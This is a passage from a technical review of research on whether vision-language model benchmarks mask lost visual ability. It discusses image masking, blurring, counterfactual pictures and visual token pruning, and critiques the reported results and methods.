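| MME (50%) | 85% | 78% | 73% | 79% | 76% | 53% |

On POPE, the models kept about 62% of their above-chance accuracy with three quarters of the picture blacked out, and almost none with all of it blacked out. The wording of the questions alone therefore helped them very little, which suggests that they relied on coarse visual cues rather than language priors. However, some of the objects were probably still clearly visible in the uncovered quarter.

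Lan and colleagues write that all the models fell to near chance without the image, but on A-OKVQA they still scored 38 to 51%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. On average, they kept about a third of their above-chance accuracy, so language priors explain part of the stability on this benchmark.

POPE accuracy also understates how much the models stopped seeing, because a model that can't find an object usually says "no", which is correct for every absent object. Lan and colleagues published a detailed breakdown for a version of the test that also offered "unknown" as an answer. With three quarters of the picture black, LLaVA's recall, the share of present objects that it found, fell from 92% to 61%. It still answered correctly for 95% of the absent objects, so its overall accuracy fell only about half as much, from 94% to 78%. Five of the other six models had similar results, losing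 27 to 37 points of recall and 14 to 20 points of accuracy.

The same habit complicates the result for the all-black image. In the version with "unknown", six of the seven models answered "no" to almost every question, which gives 50% on a balanced test regardless of any expectations about common objects. "No" is also a sensible answer to whether a black picture contains a baseball glove. The score shows that the models did not use such expectations for a black image, but they might still use them for a blurry photo of a kitchen.

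The main evidence that damaging the image can substantially lower POPE scores comes from heavy noise. At 75% noise, Gemma-3-12B scored 54% and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 60%, both close to chance. The same noise lowered scores much less on A-OKVQA and MME.

### Hiding or replacing the object

When an arbitrary part of the picture is covered, it is unclear whether the model can still see the relevant object. Lan and colleagues therefore took photographs that contained the object and altered them in three ways. A mask blacked out only the object's pixels, a box blacked out the whole rectangle around it, and an image editor replaced it with an unrelated object. After filtering and manual checks, 117 photographs were suitable for the replacement test.

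The table shows how often each model said the object was present. The last column gives each model's rate of wrong "yes" answers on ordinary photographs without the object, measured on the version of POPE with an "unknown" option.

| Model | Original | Masked | Boxed | Replaced | Ordinary photo without the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% | 12% |
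| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% | 1% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | not reported | 5% |

The results for masked objects look worse than they are. A mask leaves a black hole in the exact shape of the object, and a glove-shaped hole on a baseball player's hand is good evidence of a glove. When a box hid the outline too, the models said "yes" less often. Even then, a person might reasonably guess that the glove is behind the box.

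Replacing the object is a fairer test, because the image shows something else in its place and the right answer is clearly "no". The six models tested still answered "yes" 27 to 63% of the time, compared with 1 to 12% on ordinary photographs without the object. This is probably because the rest of the scene still suggests the missing object, as a baseball field suggests a glove. The models did respond to the change, though, with the "yes" rate falling by 66 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and 34 for LLaVA.

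Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly the models favoured "yes", using the margin

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

where p is the probability the model gives to each answer. A margin of zero means that the two are equally likely. On the original photographs, the average margin was 4.56, which corresponds to odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of "yes". It fell to 2.20 with the object masked (9 to 1), 1.14 with it boxed and 1.05 with it replaced (both about 3 to 1). With an all-black image it was −0.14, or roughly even.

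Masking the object lowered the margin in 86% of cases, but most answers were still "yes". An answer changes only when the margin crosses zero, so smaller losses of evidence don't affect accuracy.

### Answers outside "yes" and "no"

Adding "unknown" as an option made little difference for most models, which suggests that they don't give confident answers about ruined pictures simply because the test requires an answer. LLaVA never chose "unknown" under any of the reported conditions, and no model chose it more than 9% of the time when three quarters of the picture was black.

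The two largest models behaved differently from the others under heavy noise. Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of the questions and Gemma-3-12B for 78%. Qwen3-VL-32B was right on about 80% of the questions it did answer, compared with 60% when it had to answer all of them. Evidently it could identify, at least roughly, the questions it had too little information to answer. Its accuracy still fell to 15%, because the grader counts "unknown" as wrong.

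Alternatively, the stability may come from closed questions in general. Lan and colleagues checked this with AMBER, a benchmark that has models describe a picture freely and compares the objects they mention with a list of the objects in it. Coverage is the share of the listed objects that appear in the description, and CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture.

The descriptions were also fairly stable. With three quarters of the picture black, coverage fell by between a fifth and a little over a third, depending on the model, and CHAIR rose from 5–8% to 9–12%. Under heavy noise, no model lost more than about an eighth of its coverage. The yes/no format therefore can't be the whole explanation. But free description is also an imperfect test, because it doesn't require a model to mention any particular object. Most of the models covered only about half of the listed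 objects before the pictures were degraded, and they could stop detecting small objects without any change in their descriptions.

Gemma's results suggest that a falling score can also exaggerate a loss. Under heavy noise it scored near chance on POPE, but its coverage on AMBER fell only from 46.6% to 41.0%. When it was offered "unknown" as an option and did not choose it, it said "yes" every time. The comparison is loose because the two benchmarks use different pictures. Still, Gemma could apparently make out many objects in noisy images while giving useless answers to yes/no questions about them.

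Lan and colleagues also ran a ranking test on the 117 replaced-object photographs. They asked the model for a list of likely objects and checked how highly it ranked the object's name among all possible first words. The median rank was 85th on the original photographs and 458th after the replacement. They take the low starting rank as a sign that the model represents the object only weakly. But a list can begin with any object in the picture, or with a word like "the", so a low rank is weak evidence of what the model detected. The large drop after the replacement is better evidence, and it suggests that the model detected the change.

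They also looked for a cause inside the vision encoder. Tokens from different parts of the picture became more alike in the later layers, and their effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the vectors span, dropped sharply after layer 12. This might make local detail harder to recover. The evidence is only suggestive, because similar vectors can still differ in ways that matter, and the researchers did not test whether the change affected any answers.

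### Which answers survive a blur

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps and tracked individual answers. They counted an answer as stable only if it stayed the same at every step, which excludes answers that change and later return to the original by luck.

Of the answers from the three small models tested, 32% (Qwen2.5-VL-3B), 29% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and 48% (LLaVA-1.6-7B) were stable up to the strongest blur, at which the researchers say object outlines are indistinguishable. Over the same range, accuracy across all questions fell by 23, 28 and 12 points respectively. The blur had a fixed width in pixels, so it removed less detail from large pictures, such as those in the high-resolution benchmark HR-Bench.

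Zhou and colleagues' most striking example is RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels. With detail missing from the images, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. They conclude that the benchmark gives credit for answers that don't depend on the missing detail.

The 93.3% is less surprising than it looks, because stable answers are by definition the same as the original ones and so are exactly as accurate as they were on the sharp pictures. A model that said "no" to every badly blurred picture would also keep all of its original "no" answers, about half of the total, without seeing anything. Lan and colleagues' models did almost exactly this with black images. A stable answer on a yes/no test may therefore come from a coarse cue or from a default answer.

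HallusionBench, a 2024 test of visual illusions and false descriptions, has some questions that require the picture and others for which the picture is only a supplement. As the blur increased, the stable answers of both Qwen models lost accuracy faster on the questions that require the picture, which helps show that the method measures something about vision.

### Pictures that contradict expectation

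Researchers can also leave the evidence visible and make the expected answer wrong. If a picture shows an ostrich with three legs, a model that counts the legs will answer "three", while one that relies on general facts about ostriches will answer "two". On ordinary pictures, both methods give the same answer, so the score can't distinguish them.

HallusionBench was an early test of this kind, with altered pictures among its 527 items. VLind-Bench (2025) added a sequence of four checks, in which a failure counts as reliance on a language prior only if the model passed the earlier checks. ViLP (2025), which has 900 items, also uses pictures that contradict what a model would expect. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues point out in *Seeing is Believing* (2026) that these tests assume every model has the same expectations and report only accuracy.

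In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built a cleaner comparison from 554 pairs of pictures. An image generator made a normal picture of a familiar subject and then changed the number of one feature, for example by giving a rabbit four ears or a car six wheels. The researchers checked every pair by hand. Models had to give the number of the changed feature, either by choosing from four options or by completing a sentence.

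| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People, four options | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models, four options | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Average of 16 models, open-ended | 90.9% | 46.8% |

The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so most of the errors were not random miscounts. Dropping the answer options made almost no difference, so the problem in this test is how little of the picture the ordinary question requires, not the answer format.

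The two commercial models in the study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, both did worse on the altered pictures than the best open models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, compared with 64.6% for the open model Gemma-4-31B. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes for these tests. Turning reasoning on for four open models raised their accuracy on the altered pictures by an average of only 3.8 points, but the researchers did not try this with the commercial models.

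The formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of how much these expectations could hide. Suppose the models count correctly in 49.5% of the normal pictures, as they do in the altered ones, and guess the rest from expectation. About 83% of those guesses must be right for the models to reach 91.6% overall. If the models then lost the ability to count, their accuracy on normal pictures would fall by only about 8 points. The true drop is probably larger, because a model may count correctly in a normal picture but still give the usual number for an altered one.

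The expectation seems to come from recognizing the subject in the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with general words such as "animal", and accuracy hardly changed. Blurring everything except the counted parts, which makes the subject harder to recognize, raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points. A coarse view that is enough to identify a parrot is therefore also enough, combined with general knowledge, to answer how many wings it has.

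Missing parts were harder for the models than extra ones. When a part was missing, they gave the usual number of parts in 64 to 67% of cases, compared with 22 to 36% when the picture had extra parts. A test of lost vision that shows only normal animals would not detect this error, because a model can overlook missing legs and still count a normal animal's legs correctly.

### Seen but not reported

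A wrong answer about an altered picture doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the alteration. Zhou and colleagues studied 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changed a count. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the altered ones. They then trained small classifiers to read the count from the activity in each layer of the language model.

In about half of the cases where this model gave the expected number instead of the true one, a classifier at some middle layer gave the true number a probability above 50%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the share was 62.5%. In the final layers, the expected number usually had the higher probability. In many of these cases, the right count had evidently reached the language model, which then failed to use it.

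Alzahrani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by increasing the attention that 14 open models gave to the counted parts, which raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 3.3 points. This small gain is an upper estimate because they chose the best of twelve settings for each model.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that showing the normal picture next to the altered one often helps when the change is easy to compare, as with counts. But some models barely improved, and some became even more likely to answer with what is normally true instead of what the altered picture shows.

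### Measuring each model against its own expectations

Ma and colleagues found that different models have the same expected answer less than 80% of the time. For one small model, the expected color of a dolphin is pink, so a picture of a pink dolphin doesn't contradict it. In earlier benchmarks, models could answer more than 15% of the items correctly without the image.

Their own benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 pictures of unusual but possible scenes, such as a square watermelon. They used a language model to list 1,200 common expectations and three real exceptions to each. They then searched the web for photographs of the exceptions and generated pictures where they found too few. Annotators wrote a four-option question for each picture, avoiding words like "unusual" that would give the exception away.

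Each model answers every question twice, first without the picture and then with it. The first answer serves as the model's own expectation. Ma and colleagues discard the items that the model gets right without the picture and compute the prior adherence rate:

PAR = (wrong blind answers that the model repeats with the picture) / (all wrong blind answers)

Accuracy covers the same remaining items.

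| Model | Right without the picture (of 4,500) | PAR | Accuracy with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 26.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 28.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 30.4% | 65.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 102 | 30.0% | 63.0% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 182 | 51.5% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 119 | 37.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 236 | 63.2% | 28.8% |

Without the picture, GPT-5.5 got 39 items right, while random guessing would get about 1,125. The model's expectations almost always lead to a wrong answer on this test, so they can't inflate its score, and a correct answer is much better evidence that it saw the picture than on an ordinary four-option test. When GPT-5.5 was wrong with the picture, it nearly always repeated the answer it had given without it.

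In Ma and colleagues' results, larger models mostly rely less on prior expectations, although the paper concludes that they are no better at resisting them. In the InternVL3.5 family, PAR falls at every step, from 51.5% at 2 billion parameters to a still substantial 30.0% at 38 billion. The Qwen2.5-VL family shows the same pattern.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. GPT-5.5's PAR averages 19% across the benchmark's six categories but is 26% overall, while for InternVL3.5-2B the two figures almost match. No mix of category sizes would produce both results. The broad ordering of the categories is more believable, because every model gave the expected answer rather than the one shown most often on scientific and mathematical questions, such as a sum with a wrong answer written on a blackboard.

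A better score on this kind of test doesn't always mean better vision. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on sentences about rare but real situations, without any pictures, its accuracy rose from 51.3% to 59.0% and its PAR fell from 42.7% to 35.1%. Its scores on two general vision benchmarks barely changed, so the training most likely weakened its expectations and left its vision unchanged. If so, a drop in the score could come from stronger expectations as easily as from worse vision.

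Artificial pictures can be ambiguous. *CounterCount* relies on them entirely, and *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes how hard it is to generate clear altered images. Image generators may themselves favour familiar shapes and colours, so a request for a five-legged dog can produce a four-legged one or a blur where the fifth leg should be. People's near-perfect scores on *CounterCount* are good evidence that its pictures are clear. Ma and colleagues had reviewers check each item but do not report how well people do on the test.

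Models don't always fail on pictures that contradict what is normal, either. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. Its analysis relies on cases where a model names the colour in the picture when asked what it sees, and the normal colour when asked what is usual. A large patch of the wrong colour is probably easier to notice than a missing leg.

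### Changing the question and keeping the picture

The wording of a question also affects how much of the picture a model needs to answer it. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took 540 pictures from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. Gemini based three of them on the original question or on simpler questions about the picture, and wrote the fourth from the picture alone. Another language model graded the answers.

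All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the picture alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 64.6% to 31.6%, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%. The open model Qwen3.5-9B scored highest, at 42.0%, although Singla and colleagues describe a wide gap between open models, at 10 to 16%, and commercial ones.

The pictures were the same throughout, so the drop must come from the questions. But this doesn't show that the original questions were easy to guess, because the new ones were written to be very difficult. They often required several steps of reasoning, so a model could see the picture perfectly and still fail. They also contained more mistakes, with human reviewers correcting 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied for the hardest set, compared with 12 to 22% for the others.

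Without the pictures, six open models scored 1 to 9% on every set of questions, including the original set, on which they had scored 40 to 69% with the pictures. Language priors therefore explain little of their success even on the original questions. Singla and colleagues did not test blurred pictures, so coarse visual cues could still explain much of that success.

When the prompt included simpler questions about the same picture, along with their answers, the models' accuracy on the new questions rose by about 18 points in the two sets that Gemini had built from such simpler questions. Singla and colleagues take this to mean that the models had failed to gather the visual evidence. But the added answers are themselves facts about the picture, so the models may have improved by reading those facts instead of looking for them.

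## Do compressed models lose vision without losing benchmark points?

Compression is the most direct way to test whether benchmarks hide lost vision, because it removes a known share of the visual input from an otherwise unchanged model. The model can lose a lot of vision with little change in its benchmark score. Chien, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*, removed 1% of the visual tokens from MiniGPT-v2, a model that can mark objects in a picture. Its accuracy at locating objects fell from 87.35% to 18.58%, but its accuracy on GQA, which asks about everyday scenes and takes short free answers, fell only from 59.6% to 58.77%.

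### How models drop and merge tokens

Visual tokens account for much of the computation needed to run a vision-language model. LLaVA-1.5 turns one picture into 576 tokens and its successor, LLaVA-NeXT, into as many as 2,880, far more than a typical question contains. Each layer of the language model compares the tokens with one another, and the computation for that step grows with the square of the number of tokens. Token pruning discards some of the visual tokens, and token merging combines several into one. Many of these methods need no retraining, because a language model can process inputs of different lengths.

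FastV is a well-known pruning method that works inside the language model. The model first processes all the tokens through two layers, as *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains. FastV then ranks the visual tokens by how much attention they receive from the last token of the prompt, where attention is the weight with which one token draws information from another. It keeps the highest-ranked visual tokens, perhaps a quarter of them, and discards the rest before the remaining layers.

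This attention is a poor guide to which tokens matter. Across 8,910 POPE samples, FastV tended to keep tokens from the bottom of the picture. When the number of tokens was cut by three quarters, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept an average of 89.8% of its scores on eight benchmarks using FastV, 95.0% using tokens chosen at random and 96.4% using pooling, which averages neighbouring tokens. With a reversed FastV, which keeps the quarter of the tokens with the least attention, the model retained 70.8%. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they overstate how much the model could still see.

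### Smaller pictures

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, compared four compression methods with simply shrinking the picture, which engineers call downsampling. To match a method that removes a share C of the tokens, they divided the picture's width and height by D, where

1/D² = 1 − C

Removing 75% of the tokens corresponds to halving the image's width and height. Removing 99% corresponds to dividing both by ten, which reduces an average POPE photograph to about 58 by 48 pixels. The table shows Qwen2-VL-7B's scores on five of the eight benchmarks.

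| Benchmark | Full picture | A quarter of the pixels | A hundredth of the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general, multiple choice) | 78.9 | 75.0 | 51.6 |
| POPE (objects, yes/no) | 88.4 | 86.2 | 72.8 |
| GQA (everyday scenes, free answers) | 62.3 | 59.2 | 43.5 |
| ChartQA (charts, free answers) | 81.6 | 65.0 | 12.1 |
| OCRBench (reading text, free answers) | 80.7 | 64.9 | 13.2 |

With a quarter of the pixels, the model lost about a fifth of its score on charts and text, but only 5% on MMBench and GQA and 2.5% on POPE. Someone who ran only MMBench, GQA and POPE would conclude that little had changed. With a hundredth of the pixels, the model kept 65% of its MMBench score but only 16% of its OCRBench score. If guessing earns 25% on MMBench, the model kept about half of its above-chance score there.

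Downsampling also beat all four more sophisticated methods on five to seven of the eight benchmarks, depending on how many tokens the researchers removed. With 93.75% of the tokens gone, for example, it scored 66.4 on MMBench, while FastV, the best of the four, scored 57.1. The main exception was ChartQA, where downsampling scored 12.7 and a method called PruMerge+ scored 30.0. Pruning discards whole patches but can leave the others sharp, so the model may still read a number that downsampling would blur.

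Liao and colleagues conclude that many questions in general benchmarks need only a low-resolution view of the picture. The downsampling scores support this directly. Downsampling's lead over the other methods is weaker evidence, because pruning may lower scores for reasons other than lost detail. A downsampled picture is still normal input for Qwen2-VL, which accepts pictures of many sizes, but pruning leaves gaps in the tokens that were absent from the model's training.

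### Simple and difficult questions

Liao and colleagues then used downsampling to sort the questions that the model got right with the full picture. They called a question simple if the model still got it right with the smaller picture, and difficult if it didn't. With 75% of the tokens removed, FastV scored 95.9% on the simple MMBench questions and 45.2% on the difficult ones. Their proposed evaluation, VTC-Bench, scores compression methods only on the difficult questions.

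The examples suggest that the sorting picks out questions about detail. One difficult question asks which month is wettest in Christchurch, which requires comparing twelve values on a chart, and another asks how many types of fruit are in a bowl. A simple one asks what is at the top of a food web. The pictures in the two groups have similar brightness, contrast, colourfulness and size, so dark or tiny pictures alone don't explain the difference between the groups.

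Part of the result is circular, though, because downsampling scores 0% on the difficult questions and 100% on the simple ones by definition. Liao and colleagues write that the advanced methods overtake downsampling on the difficult questions, but a method needs only one correct answer to do that.

The 50-point gap between the groups is also suspect, because the same model, Qwen2-VL-7B, was used both to sort the questions and to measure the gap. Some of its original right answers were probably lucky guesses, or only slightly more likely than another option, and almost any disturbance could change them. Those questions end up in the difficult group whether or not they need fine detail.

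Testing a different model on the same groups gives a fairer estimate. Liao and colleagues ran three of the methods on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, using the groups produced with Qwen2-VL-7B. FastV's gap on MMBench was 23.0 points, down from 50.7 with Qwen2-VL-7B. Averaged over the five benchmarks used for both models, the gap fell from between 36 and 39 points to between 20 and 26, depending on the method. Roughly 30 to 45% of the original gap therefore seems specific to Qwen2-VL-7B. On GQA, however, FastV's gap was about 30 points for both models.

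Compression may not explain even the remaining gap. Qwen2-VL-7B scores 100% on both groups with the full image because Liao and colleagues discarded every question it got wrong. They did not filter the questions this way for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and they do not report how it did on each group with all of its tokens. If it already did worse on the difficult group, those questions are harder regardless of compression. The split is a reasonable way to find questions that may need detail, but the size of the gap is not a good measure of how much detail they need.

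### Answering questions and finding objects

In RefCOCO, the location test in the MiniGPT-v2 experiment, the model gets a phrase describing an object and has to draw a box around it, with the usual IoU pass mark of 0.5. MiniGPT-v2 uses 256 tokens per picture, so removing 1% removes only two or three. Losing so few tokens can't erase most objects from view, so something else must have gone wrong.

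Chien and colleagues traced the problem to position numbers, which mark each token's place in the language model's input sequence. Visual tokens enter in a fixed order, so a token's number also indicates which part of the picture it came from. Pruning can corrupt these numbers in two ways. Some methods pass on the surviving tokens in order of importance instead of their original order. The language model also numbers the tokens it receives from one upwards, so a token from the middle of the picture can get a number that belongs to the top.

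Chien and colleagues tested this fault separately from the loss of tokens by shuffling or shifting the position numbers in LLaVA-1.5 without removing any tokens. In both cases, accuracy dropped substantially on RefCOCO but hardly changed on GQA. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a token's original position from its vector. The classifier was right 98.37% of the time at the first layer of the vision encoder, but only 2.61% of the time at the layer whose output LLaVA passes to its language model. A more complex classifier might recover more position information, but the language model apparently depends on the position numbers to locate objects.

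The repair keeps each remaining token's original number and adds no computation. The table shows accuracy on RefCOCO before and after the repair, with half the tokens removed.

| Model | All tokens | Half removed | Half removed, original numbers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.1% | 15.3% | 51.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 87.6% | 56.4% | 75.5% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 86.0% | 49.2% | 73.5% |
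| MiniGPT-v2 | 88.7% | 2.7% | 68.9% |
| Shikra | 87.7% | 9.4% | 49.3% |

Most of the collapse was therefore a repairable fault in the coordinates, and the models could still detect most objects. The loss that remains after the repair depends partly on which tokens the method keeps. Shikra reached 79.0% with randomly chosen tokens that kept their original numbers.

Until someone repairs it, the fault is still a real loss, because the model can no longer tell where things are. Yet removing half of the tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's GQA score by only 1.5 points, and the repair recovered one of them. GQA has no answer options, so multiple choice can't explain why the score held up. Most of GQA's questions don't seem to need exact positions.

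### Losses that remain after the repair

Heavier pruning does damage that correct position numbers can't undo. In *Nüwa*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens from 576 to 64 using several methods, including their own, also called Nüwa, and VisionZip, which selects tokens as they leave the vision encoder.

| Tokens kept | MMBench | GQA | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 64.7 | 61.9 | 58.30 |
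| 64, FastV | 48.0 | 46.1 | 2.73 |
| 64, VisionZip | 60.1 | 55.1 | 4.04 |
| 64, VisionZip with repaired positions | 61.8 | 55.6 | 11.57 |
| 64, Nüwa | 62.0 | 58.3 | 29.43 |

With VisionZip, the model kept 93% of its MMBench score but only 7% of its RefCOCO score. Huang and colleagues spread the surviving tokens' position numbers back over the full range, but most of the loss remained. The same repair helped more with 128 tokens, raising RefCOCO from 4.49 to 21.39. FastV's result also suggests that positions are only part of the problem, because FastV already keeps each token's original position number, according to Huang and colleagues.

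Nüwa divides the picture into a grid, keeps the most informative tokens from each cell and merges nearby tokens into some of them. Huang and colleagues tested it with and without the grid, using 128 tokens in both cases. Without the grid, the model scored 62.98 on MMBench but only 6.35 on RefCOCO, which tests whether it can locate objects from a description. With the grid, it scored 63.40 and 45.09. An engineer who compared the two versions only on MMBench would see a difference of 0.4 points and could easily choose the version without the grid because it is simpler.

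Methods can rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of test. Pooling scored lower than VisionZip on MMBench (at most 48.7 against 60.1) but higher on RefCOCO (12.01 against 4.04). Pooling covers the whole picture evenly, which probably helps a model locate things.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *D²Pruner*, found a similar contrast in a newer model, InternVL-2.5-8B. The table shows the share of its original performance that the model kept with 90% of its tokens removed.

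| Method | General benchmarks | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| FastV | 88.3% | 34.5% |
| DART | 85.5% | 22.2% |
| DivPrune | 91.0% | 40.7% |
| D²Pruner | 96.7% | 85.7% |

The general benchmarks here are two yes/no tests, two captioning tests and three tests with short free answers. None lists answer options as MMBench does, yet most of the loss in the models' ability to locate objects still does not show up in their scores.

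D²Pruner's result shows that the choice of tokens matters a lot. The method corrects FastV's bias toward certain parts of the picture by dividing each token's attention by the average attention at that position over 1,000 photographs. It then avoids keeping tokens that are too similar or too close together. With these changes, a tenth of the tokens was enough to locate most objects. FastV also did well under lighter pruning, keeping 97.3% of the model's performance at locating objects with half the tokens. That fits Chien and colleagues' diagnosis, since a method that leaves the position numbers alone shouldn't cause a collapse when it prunes lightly.

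Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B. With 77.8% of its tokens pruned, the model kept 18.8% of its RefCOCO performance using FastV and 23.2% using random pruning. These scores appear to come from about 100 items per test set, enough to show a collapse but too few to tell which method is better.

### Hard tests with little room to fall

In some cases, the benchmark score doesn't fall. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMMU-Pro before and after removing 90% of its visual tokens. The model scored 33.23% with all of its tokens, 33.35% after pruning with FastV, 33.70% with FasterVLM, and 30.29% with random pruning.

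Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that many of the tokens were redundant. That is reasonable for MMMU-Pro, but the model needs the discarded tokens for RefCOCO. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, FastV removed a nearly identical share of tokens from the same model, and its RefCOCO score fell from 58.30 to 2.73.

The low starting score is another reason for caution. MMMU-Pro has four-option and ten-option versions. If Wu and colleagues used the four-option version, 33% is only eight points above chance, which leaves little room for the score to fall.

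Wen and colleagues' results on Visual Haystack show how this floor can hide a loss. The test asks whether an object appears in one particular picture, which the model may first have to find among others. When LLaVA-1.5-7B received only the relevant picture, it scored 86.46% with all of its tokens and 76.30% after FastV removed 77.8% of them. With ten pictures to search, it scored 53.47% with all of its tokens and 52.06% after pruning. The gap shrank from about ten points to 1.4 because even the full model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

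### The effect of answer options

The location results show that masking can occur without a list of options, but options can still hide part of a loss. UniPruneBench, from *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2025), tests ten compression methods on ten datasets. Two of the datasets involve reading text in pictures, SEED-Bench-2-Plus with four options per question and OCRBench with free answers. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores before and after 88.9% of its tokens were pruned at random. The last column assumes that guessing earns 25% on the two multiple-choice tests and nothing on OCRBench.

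| Benchmark | All tokens | 11.1% of tokens | Share of score lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 79.8 | 64.8 | 19% | 27% |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 69.6 | 48.0 | 31% | 48% |
| OCRBench | 78.3 | 31.7 | 60% | 60% |

Before correcting for chance, the losses on the two reading tests differ by about 29 percentage points. The correction reduces the difference to about 11 points, so random guessing explains more than half of the original difference. The rest could come from better-than-random guessing among the options or from differences between the tests' pictures and questions. The corrected losses on the two multiple-choice tests also differ by 21 points, so what a question asks about matters at least as much as whether it has options.

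Scores on the reading tests moved in opposite directions for a weaker model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. After random pruning of two thirds of its tokens, its score rose from 38.8 to 40.6 on SEED-Bench-2-Plus and fell from 30.2 to 24.8 on OCRBench.

The most extreme case is VTW, a method that removes every visual token partway through the model's layers. At a setting equivalent to removing 77.8% of the tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 30.2 to 1.0 on OCRBench and from 80.1 to 0.0 on POPE, but only from 68.2 to 64.5 on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test of school science. Unusable replies probably caused some of the collapse, because the model also scored 1.1 on the Chinese version of MMBench, far below chance.

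### Averages that hide losses

Researchers often summarize a compression method by averaging the share of the original score that the model keeps on each benchmark. Benchmarks whose scores barely fall raise this average, which can hide a loss that is visible in the separate scores. In Huang and colleagues' results, a method called PyramidDrop cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMBench score from 64.7 to 33.3, but its ScienceQA score only from 69.5 to 69.2.

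Lin, Parker and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Recover Visual Evidence Lost to Token Compression?* that ScienceQA strongly influenced the published results for Adaptive-VoCo, a method that compresses each picture into one to four tokens. On average, Adaptive-VoCo kept 89.3% of the full model's performance, compared with 81.0% for a version that always uses one token. Without ScienceQA, the lead shrinks from 8.3 points to 3.4. Models can answer many ScienceQA questions from the text alone, so a large part of the lead may not come from seeing more of the picture.

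Averages can also include abilities that improve for unrelated reasons. When Peng and colleagues used a method called GPrune to remove two thirds of InternVL3-8B's tokens, the model scored lower on eight of nine tests and higher on the ninth, which measures instruction following. They suggest that fewer visual tokens give the text more weight. Pruning lowered the average of the nine scores by almost two points, from 72.24 to 70.43. Their table lists the full model's average as 70.02, which makes pruning look like an improvement.

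### Detail that is gone and detail that goes unused

Compression can destroy a detail, or keep it in a form that the language model fails to use. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a compressed picture keeps the shape of a building but loses the small address on it. If compression makes two pictures identical, and a question has a different right answer for each, no change to the language model can make it answer correctly for both.

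They turn this into an upper limit on accuracy. Group the pictures so that each group C contains those with identical compressed versions. For a given question, the best possible language model can do no better than give each group its most common right answer, so its accuracy is at most

(1/N) × Σ (number of pictures in C that share the most common right answer)

where N is the total number of pictures and the sum runs over all the groups.

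Suppose each picture contains two facts, each of which can be 0 or 1, so there are four possible pictures. A compressor that keeps only the first fact sorts them into two groups of two. Each group contains one picture whose second fact is 0 and one whose second fact is 1, so accuracy on questions about the second fact can't exceed 50%. Accuracy on questions about the first fact can still be 100%, so a benchmark that asks only about that fact would show no loss, even with open-ended questions and perfect grading.

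Real compressed pictures are rarely identical, so the limit seldom applies exactly. Two very similar sets of tokens may still differ in a way that a better-trained language model could use. The distinction is still useful for the position-number fault. Lin and colleagues count position numbers as part of the compressed picture when they depend on the image. By that definition, renumbering the tokens destroys location information before it reaches the language model, unless the tokens themselves still contain it. Chien and colleagues' repair works because it restores that information before the language model receives the tokens.

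### Other ways to shrink or retrain a model

Engineers can also make a model cheaper to run by storing its parameters at lower precision (quantization), deleting some of them (weight pruning) or using a smaller model. They can also retrain a model for a new purpose. These changes alter the network but can leave the number and order of the visual tokens untouched, so they shouldn't cause the position-number fault. The RefCOCO results are therefore a poor guide to how much vision a quantized or retrained model loses.

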